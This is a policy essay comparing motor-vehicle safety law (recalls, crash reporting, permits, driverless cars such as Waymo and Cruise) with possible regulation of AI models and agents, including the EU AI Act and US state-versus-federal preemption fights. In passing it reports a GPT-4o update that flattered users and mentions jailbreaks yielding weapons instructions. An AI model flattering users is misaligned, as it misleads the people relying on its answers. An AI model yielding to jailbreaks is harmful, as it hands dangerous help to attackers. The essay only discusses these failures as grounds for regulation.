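Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to a carmaker's duty to report a defect, but it applies only once the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

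Article 79 lets a national authority investigate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system poses such a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its own territory. Other member states and the Commission can then object, and the Commission settles any dispute.

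For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it can hold talks with the developer and make the developer's promises binding, much as NHTSA usually gets a recall by negotiation.

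Regulators have already used older laws to take AI products off the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the sexualised images.

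In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models as part of settlements. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after its system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

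These powers apply only to particular wrongs. Italy could act because of how OpenAI handled personal data, and the FTC has to show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A model that helped people to make weapons might break neither kind of law. The suspension powers in the FRONTIER Act would fill that gap only when a catastrophe was imminent. Neither those powers nor the older laws would produce routine recalls like the thousand or so that NHTSA oversees each year.

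### What counts as a defect?

An inflator that explodes is plainly defective, because no inflator should explode. There is no comparable list of correct results for a general-purpose AI model. Every such model sometimes gives false or harmful answers, so every model on the market would need a recall if one bad answer counted as a defect.

American car law offers a partial solution. In the 1975 case, the court looked for a significant number of failures, which depended on circumstances including how many parts had failed and how serious the results were. It also counted failures caused by foreseeable abuse. The wheels had broken on trucks that owners had overloaded, but General Motors couldn't escape responsibility just by blaming the owners. The Tesla recall applied similar thinking to software.

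For an AI model, that would mean a developer couldn't dismiss a failure merely because a user had tried to get round its safeguards, since people will obviously try. But someone eventually finds a way past almost every model's safeguards, so a regulator would have to consider how easy the method was, how much harm followed and whether the developer had fixed the flaw promptly. A method that any teenager could copy from a website to get working instructions for a nerve agent would justify a recall, but one that took experts weeks to find and produced insults would not.

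A regulator could also compare a model with its developer's own promises. OpenAI had already published guidelines against its models flattering users when it released the faulty GPT-4o update, so the update failed the company's own standard. This test is easy to apply, but it rewards developers that promise little. It would work better alongside a minimum standard set by law.

New EU rules on compensation, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. Courts may work out what this means for AI, but only case by case, after people have been hurt, and only for harms the law covers, such as injury, property damage and loss of data.

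Regulators should not order recalls over opinions or bad taste. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced historically absurd ones, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. That was a sensible commercial decision, but a government that could call such output a defect could use the same power against answers it disliked. Limiting compulsory recalls to physical harm, serious financial loss, crime and clearly illegal content would reduce that danger.

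### Showing that the fix works

A mechanic can fix a car with a faulty Takata airbag inflator by replacing that part, but a fault in an AI model usually can't be traced to one part. Any update to a model, including one that removes a fault, can also create new faults. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

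To check a fix, a developer should rerun the conversations that exposed the fault, try new variations of them, and repeat the stored tests it would run after any update. It should then measure how often the fault occurs in real use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 of every 10,000 conversations about health, and the developer believes an update will halve that rate. The developer would need to examine about 120,000 such conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

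A large developer might collect that many conversations in hours. A hospital with 200 such conversations a day would need more than three years, so it would have to rely on the developer's figures or share data with other hospitals. Giving the update to a random half of users first would allow the most reliable comparison, but if the old model is seriously dangerous, it would be wrong to leave the other half using it. The developer should then restrict the feature for everyone and compare the versions on stored conversations.

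An independent tester should repeat part of the test, as NHTSA's engineers did with Tesla's warnings. The regulator should also ask whether customers can undo the fix. Developers often let businesses choose an older version of a model or give the model their own instructions, and either could bring the fault back, like Tesla's optional setting. In a compulsory recall, the developer would have to remove those options or at least show how many customers were still using them.

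### The harm of switching a model off

NHTSA tells most owners of cars with Takata airbags not to have the airbags disabled while waiting for parts, because an airbag is much more likely to protect them than to explode. The agency supports "do not drive" warnings only for the most dangerous cars.

The same comparison applies to AI. A chatbot that sometimes gets medical questions wrong may still be safer than what its users would otherwise use, which might be a worse model or nothing at all. If a regulator withdrew a hosted model and its users moved to an open-weight one with fewer safeguards, the recall could increase the harm. A model that was helping people build weapons would be different, because even a short delay in withdrawing it could be disastrous, and most users could manage without it for a few days.

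People also become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still several hundred thousand people, some of whom described the model as a friend. OpenAI presented the removal as an ordinary retirement, but a sudden recall would affect these users at least as badly.

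A company may have spent months testing its software with one version of a model, and a replacement may format its answers differently or refuse requests that the old one accepted. For a minor fault, a regulator could let existing customers keep using the model for a fixed period with the risky feature switched off. It could also require developers to keep a tested earlier version ready to run, so that hospitals and other essential services still have a model to use if a faulty update is withdrawn.

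## What happened when vehicle rules met cars driven by AI?

Self-driving cars are the most direct test of whether vehicle rules can govern AI, because the driver is an AI system. American regulators have acted fastest where a company needed a permit to operate, because they could restrict or suspend the permit at once. Recalls took longer, and one may not have fixed the fault. Crash reports left out some of the most worrying driving because the cars hadn't hit anything.

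### Rules written for a person at the wheel

An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, unlike driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which engineers call Level 2. The best-known American example of an automated system is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and runs driverless taxis in 15 cities.

Several federal safety standards were written for cars with a human driver. The driver must be able to see which gear the car is in, the windscreen must have wipers, and a label about the tyres must be on the "driver's side". The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) explains that most driverless cars have complied by keeping controls that nobody uses. A manufacturer that wants to leave them out can ask NHTSA for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's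 robotaxi company, Zoox, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA was still considering the application at the end of June 2026.

In the first half of 2026, NHTSA proposed changing several of these standards for cars that no human can drive, according to the law firm Covington (2026). These cars would not need a brake pedal, for example, but would still have to stop within the same distance. The proposal doesn't cover whether the car brakes when it should, which NHTSA treats as a separate question about the driving system. A human driver's licence is supposed to show that the driver will brake when necessary.

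London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a self-driving car needs approval both as a vehicle and as a driver, and that regulators have traditionally used different evidence for each. A driving test is short because examiners assume that a person who can handle a few ordinary streets can handle others. An AI might drive those streets perfectly and still misunderstand a police officer waving it through a red light.

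California licenses the company instead. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission.

Traffic law has been slower to adapt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the DMV but carries no automatic fine. Texas has treated the owner of the driving system as the operator since 2017, which makes the owner answerable for traffic violations.

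### What companies must report after a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names, which build or run these systems, to report certain crashes if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a crash as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an airbag goes off. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away.

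The Trump administration relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June:

| | Before | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crash | Report within one day, with an update on the tenth | Report within five days, with an update when there is something new |
| Other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report, usually only if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
| Month with nothing to report | Report anyway | No report |
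| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | Normally one reports |

The longer deadline probably does little harm, because early reports are often incomplete and investigations take months. The duty is still fairly strict. A company has to report a crash once it hears of it from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028.

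The biggest flaw in the data is that companies don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far the cars drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. A company that reports more crashes than its rivals may simply drive more miles.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash at once from the car's sensors, but a carmaker whose customer crashes while using driver assistance may never hear of it. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better equipment may report more crashes because it detects more of them. The agency also warns of duplicate reports and of companies that confused automated driving with driver assistance. To work out why a car crashed, outsiders need the written account of the crash, the software version and whether the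 car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep all three confidential.

Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, complains that the order requires a description in a text box when a car's sensors can record a terabyte of data in under an hour. He wants NHTSA to use that data to simulate crashes and update its safety standards after each one. This would use the evidence much better, but the agency would need engineers and computing power that he says it has barely begun to acquire. Frequent changes to binding standards would also be hard to defend in court, given how NHTSA's earlier rules fared there.

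Even in their present form, the reports help NHTSA decide what to investigate. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into another company, Avride, after reading its crash reports and watching footage of several incidents. The cars had trouble changing lanes and dealing with vehicles or objects in the lane ahead.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

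On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company hadn't shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise said it had. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but internet problems had interfered, and the employees hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

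Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging as well. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

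General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company, so the fines were trivial. Losing permission to operate did far more damage, though General Motors also blamed the expense of building up a fleet and growing competition. The DMV could suspend the permits without first proving a defect in the software, and it did so before the recall. The suspension also gave other companies a strong reason to be fully open with officials.

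### Waymo's school buses and closed lanes

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

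Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened afterwards. As with Tesla's Autopilot, the company could install the remedy on every car without showing that it solved the problem.

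The update may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet grew and nobody has published how many stopped buses its cars met before and after it. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Software may not be the only cause. In Austin, one car stopped behind a bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison noted that human drivers can be fined or jailed for this. He ordered no recall, but he summoned the companies to meetings by the end of the month and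 threatened enforcement against those that didn't deal with the problem.

Waymo's most serious trouble with regulators came on freeways. Its cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". This was the second time in 2026 that the company had to halt freeway rides in California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

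Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy for that problem yet, so the cars would stay off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for that recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

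Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and no car hit anything, so the crash-reporting order didn't require Waymo to report those incidents. It also didn't require Waymo to report the times its cars passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Schools, police and motorists with phones supplied much of the evidence. A reporting rule for driverless cars should cover crashes and a short list of dangerous acts, starting with driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane.

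### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The best published comparison is somewhat older. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers have over the same distance in the same cities. Such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 40% to 99%.

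Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because the company must report its crashes to NHTSA and voluntarily publishes its mileage. The reinsurer Swiss Re also found far fewer insurance claims over 25 million miles, though it worked with Waymo on the study.

Some of the safety benefit may come from the cars and not the AI. Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, note that the average American vehicle is more than 12 years old, and that moving trips into newer conventional cars could alone improve safety. A robotaxi company also maintains its cars and chooses where they drive. The Congressional Research Service notes that an updated system may drive differently from earlier versions, so miles driven by those versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

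Deaths are harder to compare. The recent American average is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that they had a lower death rate. Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles by September 2025. The national average also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are deadlier than on the city streets that robotaxis mostly use, so a fair comparison would need even more miles.

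Even so, Waymo's cars probably crash considerably less often than human drivers on the streets where they have done most of their driving. This is little evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, or of Waymo's on freeways, where they have driven much less. Even if they crash less, Waymo's cars have made mistakes that few human drivers make, such as driving into a construction site.

### Who answers for the driving?

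Britain decided in advance, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government will authorise a vehicle only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes on that responsibility. The company must keep the car driving safely and legally, and can be fined or lose the authorisation if it fails to. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when properly asked to. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government must also set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which is roughly what went wrong at Cruise.

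An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car injures someone while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to show what was wrong with the software, which would often be impossible without the company's data.

The United States has no federal equivalent. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing driverless cars. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme wasn't enough. The agency is now planning standards for how well a system drives, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The rulemaking would begin by asking the public how to assess such systems, so binding standards are probably years away. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would direct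 NHTSA to write safety rules for these cars.

A global technical regulation on automated driving may come to matter more. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved it on 24 June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain. It combines tests, monitoring of cars in use, and audits of how manufacturers manage safety. It won't bind anyone in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

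| | Approval before public use | Who answers for the driving | Who pays a victim | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal rules | None for the driving system | Manufacturer, if there is a safety defect | Left to the states | Driving standards only planned |
| California | State permits | Permit holder | Whoever is liable; the company must show it can pay $5 million | In force |
| Britain | Government authorisation | Authorised company, or the licensed operator for its own duties | Insurer first | Passed in 2024; full start planned for the second half of 2027 |
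| UN regulation | Depends on the country | Mainly the manufacturer | Not covered | Approved in June 2026; not US law |

The British scheme looks best for victims, but it hasn't yet had to deal with a large fleet. The government planned to allow small passenger services from spring 2026, before the full system is in place. California has much more experience and has used its powers even against the market leader.

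### Quick recalls or approval in stages?

*Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) argues that ordinary safety standards can't adequately regulate driving automation, because they test a car in controlled conditions and the danger lies in unpredictable situations on real roads. NHTSA had instead begun to combine rapid crash reports with the threat of quick recalls. Wansley thinks this could become effective regulation if every new car could send safety data and receive updates over the air, and if every crash had to be reported. When a system proved unreasonably dangerous, a recall would restrict where it could drive until its developer had written safer code.

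London and Danks agree that conventional standards won't work, but they want much more testing before the cars' public release. They base their proposal on the approval of medicines. A developer would start with simulations and closed tracks, move on to closely watched trials in chosen conditions, and then confirm that the car is reliable on ordinary roads under supervision. The regulator would approve it only for conditions in which it had met the required standard, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

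In their scheme, the regulator approves the car together with the conditions it is meant for. A driverless lorry that carries parcels between an airport and a few depots would need new tests before it delivered to every address in the city, even if its code had not changed. They also think a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" is fairly uninformative unless the company says where the car drove.

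The obvious objection is that if driverless cars are much safer, each extra year of testing allows deaths that they would have prevented. London and Danks accept that their system would slow some development, but think the safety is worth the delay. They also concede that other road users, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part in the trials, though this is equally true of a system that relies on recalls.

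Events since then support parts of both proposals. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes is the kind of restriction Wansley recommends, but the state imposed it through a permit two days after the last reported incident, and the recall came eight days later. The school-bus recall also shows that a quick update can leave regulators asking a year later whether it worked. However, California already had a staged permit system, and it didn't prevent either the Cruise crash or Waymo's freeway incidents.

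Staged permits and quick recalls seem to work best together, since no trial can include every odd situation a car will meet. The main advantage of a permit is that a regulator can act on reasonable suspicion, whereas in a contested recall it must show a defect. For example, a company would get separate permission for freeways, lose it after a run of failures, and get it back once it had shown, on closed roads and then in supervised driving, that its cars recognised closed lanes.

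### What carries over to AI agents

A permit for a limited kind of work would suit some AI agents well. A regulator could let a company's agents pay household bills up to a set amount, and withdraw that permission after repeated errors without banning the agents from everything else. It would also be easy to apply to AI agents Britain's rule that a named company must be responsible for the driving, and the duty to report an incident after hearing of it from any source.

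Regulators would find much of the rest harder to copy. Smith and Wansley observe that driverless cars have so far operated only in fleets, which makes them easier to regulate than cars owned by millions of private individuals. If a Waymo drives into a closed lane, regulators know who operates it, but an agent running on an open-weight model may have no known operator and no permit for a regulator to suspend.

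Driving is also narrower than the work of a general-purpose AI agent, which may both write code and negotiate contracts. Driving has plenty of surprises, but a car can only steer, brake and accelerate, and its operator can keep it inside a few cities. London and Danks's approach would require separate evidence for each use, which is practical for an agent that only pays bills but not for one that will attempt whatever its user asks.

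Mistakes on the road are also visible to outsiders, since a school bus may carry a camera and a stranger can film a robotaxi from the next lane. If an AI agent pays the same invoice twice, perhaps nobody outside the company will notice, so regulators would have to rely much more on logs.

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because it counted miles and governments had spent decades counting human crashes. Few companies know how often their staff pay the wrong supplier or delete the wrong file. A company that wants to show its AI agents are safer than its employees should measure the employees' mistakes before the agents take over the work.

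## Do these rules depend on one another, and who should run them?

California kept Waymo off its freeways by restricting a state permit, and a federal agency handled the recall that followed. In American vehicle regulation, one rule or level of government often depends on another. Anyone borrowing from it for AI has to decide which rules to adopt together and which level of government should run them. In 2026 Congress argued mostly about whether federal law should stop the states from writing their own AI laws.

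### Which rules need the others

Several vehicle rules depend on records that other rules create. States enforce compulsory insurance by refusing or suspending registration. Manufacturers send recall letters to the owners listed in registration records. Insurers set premiums from past crashes, and NHTSA finds many vehicle defects through crash reports and complaints.

Penalty points depend on identifying the driver. A speed camera photographs a number plate, which identifies only the car's keeper. Britain requires the keeper to name the driver, who then gets the points. When a camera catches a speeding car in New York City, the city fines the owner but gives no points.

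Other rules can work on their own. A seat belt protects people in an unregistered car with an uninsured driver, so design standards need little support from other rules once the car is on the road. Registration worked for decades mainly as a way to trace offenders. A driving test can keep some incompetent people off the road even if nobody counts crashes, provided the police check licences.

Compulsory insurance and recalls are considerably weaker without support from other rules, but they are still useful. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that an insurance law without checks at registration achieves more than half the reduction in the share of uninsured drivers that a law with checks does. Owners repair about a third of the oldest recalled cars, even though many recall letters go to the wrong people.

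A rule that depends on another can sometimes work better with a substitute. Tesla updated nearly all of its two million recalled cars over the internet, without needing the owners' postal addresses. An AI developer can correct a hosted model the same way.

A government could usefully start with safety standards for AI models or a duty to keep logs. Compulsory insurance for people who run AI agents would be a poor place to start, because nobody could enforce it unless agents could be linked to their principals and a business, such as a bank, turned uninsured agents away.

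### New Jersey and Britain

New Jersey and Britain adopted much the same rules in different orders. McLachlan dates New Jersey's statewide driver's licences to 1906 and its tests to 1908. The table shows when each rule took effect:

| Rule | New Jersey | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | 1903 | 1904 |
| Driver's licence | 1906 | 1904 |
| Driving test | 1908 | 1935 |
| Compulsory insurance | 1973 | 1931 |
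| Periodic inspection | 1938 (safety checks on cars ended in 2010) | 1960 |
| National rules for new designs | 1968 (federal standards) | 1978 (type approval) |
| Defect recalls | 1966 (federal law) | 1979 (voluntary code) |

New Jersey tested drivers 65 years before it required them to have insurance, while Britain required insurance four years before it tested drivers. Both registered cars early, which made the later rules easier to enforce. Otherwise, politics and accidents strongly influenced the order in which the rules were introduced. For example, Queensland began issuing driver's licences in 1910 in response to its first recorded road death, according to McLachlan.

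AI policy doesn't have to follow either order, and in the United States it hasn't so far. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents, but it has no register of models and no insurance requirement. With cars, the national census of fatal crashes began only in 1975, after almost all the other measures.

### Register first, or count incidents first?

Hadfield would begin with registration, because a government can't regulate models it doesn't know about. Registration also doesn't require agreement on how to test a model or what counts as harm. CSIS, in its proposal for a national database, argues for beginning with incident data, because insurers can't price AI coverage well until they know how often AI fails and what the failures cost.

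Insurers can offer cover before they have incident data, as they did for early satellites. But incident records are more urgent than a register, because a government can't recover them once a company has deleted its logs. It could list the few companies that build frontier models at almost any time.

A register makes incident data more useful. Early road statisticians often lacked figures for the distance people drove, so they divided deaths by the number of registered vehicles. The British statistician R. J. Smeed compared 20 countries this way in 1949. The number of registered AI models would be a much worse measure of use, since one model may do a billion tasks and another almost none. With a register of developers, officials would at least know whom to ask for usage figures and could see which companies had never reported an incident.

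A law can require frontier developers both to register and to report incidents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to do both with the same official, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Smaller frontier developers would have had to report incidents but not to register, so the official might not have known that some of them existed.

AI agents are different because there are so many of them that registering each one would be expensive, and the money would be spent before anyone knew which kinds cause harm. A government could first require companies to keep logs and report serious incidents, then require identifiers for the kinds of transaction that go wrong most often.

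### Federal cars, state drivers

Governments have disagreed from the beginning about who controls cars. After complaints and several accidents, the mayor of Mannheim banned Karl Benz's car from the city's main roads. Benz then got his 1888 permit from a higher authority, the Grand Duchy of Baden. In America, control also moved to higher levels of government. Chicago was among the first cities to register cars, in 1899. New York became the first state to do so in 1901, and Congress intervened in 1966.

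Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, states can't enforce a different one. Lawyers call this preemption. A state can't demand stronger brakes than NHTSA does, for example, except in cars it buys for itself. If NHTSA has no standard for a feature, the act lets states set their own. States also license drivers, register cars, require insurance and write the traffic laws.

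Meeting a federal standard doesn't automatically protect a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit against Honda over a 1987 car without an airbag, because the federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. In 2011 it allowed a suit against Mazda over a rear seat with only a lap belt. The federal standard permitted that too, but giving manufacturers a choice of belts had not been an important aim of the standard.

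Emissions law makes an unusual exception for California, which may set stricter limits than the federal ones if the EPA grants a waiver. Other states may copy California's limits but not write their own, so manufacturers have at most two sets of rules to meet. The exception also let California's regulators help expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. However, it depends on political support in Washington. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of the waivers, and California sued.

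### Dividing the work for AI

Under a similar division for AI, the federal government would set the tests for models, collect incident reports and order withdrawals, because a developer can't train a separate model for each state. A California rule about training would in practice also apply to people in Ohio, who have no vote in California.

States would regulate users and deployers, much as they regulate drivers. They already license doctors, lawyers and insurers, so it makes sense for Utah to decide whether an AI may prescribe acne cream there. States also make most liability law. Even a federal insurance requirement for developers would rely largely on insurers that states supervise.

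AI agents would probably need both federal and state rules. Federal rules set the format of a vehicle identification number, and states regulate number plates. Similarly, a national standard could set the format of an agent's identifier, while each state decided which transactions require one and who pays if the agent causes harm.

The boundary would be harder to draw for AI than for cars, because a rule about what people may do with an AI system can force the developer to change the model. One example is Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of realistic nude images from ordinary photos, which took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The law targets one harmful use, but a company that offers an image generator has to build in a way to prevent it.

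xAI sued to block the ban as a violation of free speech, and the Justice Department supported it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that this was mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The refusal settles little about whether such laws are constitutional, but the case shows that companies can challenge state AI laws in court even if Congress never overrides them.

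### The fight over state AI laws

Congress tried and failed at least twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, including by threatening to withhold federal money, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. President Trump then sought a single national policy through an executive order in December 2025, but an executive order can't cancel state laws by itself. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to cancel them.

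The main proposals since then would treat state law very differently:

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state law |
| --- | --- |
| White House framework (March) | Overrides laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens"; keeps general laws, zoning and rules for a state's own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | For three years, overrides laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models |
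| FRONTIER Act (July) | Bars new duties on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Senate talks (September) | Would override state AI laws, but no text was public by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Much like the July FRONTIER Act, but also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
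| FRONTIER Act (November), SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Leave stronger state laws in place |

Hashim and colleagues call the last row a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for her state, Utah. The dispute isn't over, because none of these bills is law and Stan reported that the Senate negotiators wanted an override.

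### The case for one national rule

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI development inherently crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It would stop states from penalising developers for crimes that others commit with their models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) adds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

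The most persuasive argument for federal rules is that a federal agency could regulate more competently than the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the Illinois law requires audits but gives no agency an explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. California's law has a similar weakness, since xAI complies with it by publishing what Bullock considers a bare-bones safety plan.

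The federal government also has national security powers that states lack. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that the government improvised with powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process, so he wants Congress to write a proper law.

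In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw lessons for AI from self-driving cars. Two bills in 2017 would have given the federal government control over the cars' design, construction and performance and left road safety to the states, but both failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer think that adopting self-driving cars earlier would have saved many of them.

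This is weak evidence about state laws. The technology was not ready for wide use in 2017. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, in Arizona, which didn't need a federal act to allow it. California's permits later let the state act quickly against Cruise and Waymo. If the 2017 bills had passed, the companies might have argued that California's restrictions were invalid because they regulated a car's performance.

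The patchwork of state laws is also smaller for frontier models than the number of proposals suggests. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,500 pending state AI proposals, but these cover topics ranging from pricing to chatbots. Only three states have broad laws on frontier safety, and all three define a critical incident the same way. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet them all by reporting to each state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

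### The case for letting states act

States passed frontier safety laws while Congress was still debating. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's. Congress could copy them because California had already found wording that could pass and that companies could accept. Massachusetts played a similar role in motor insurance.

State laws also protect against a federal regulator that is unwilling to act. The bills would give most of the work to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety when Bullock wrote. Hashim objects to Anthropic's draft on related grounds. The draft would not let the department set safety standards for models, so if it overrode state laws and its rules became outdated, only another act of Congress could strengthen them.

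Much depends on how broadly Congress words its override of state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported on the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte. Bullock thinks the draft's benefits didn't justify its effect on state law. No existing statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it, but he doubts they would confine it to the three frontier safety laws.

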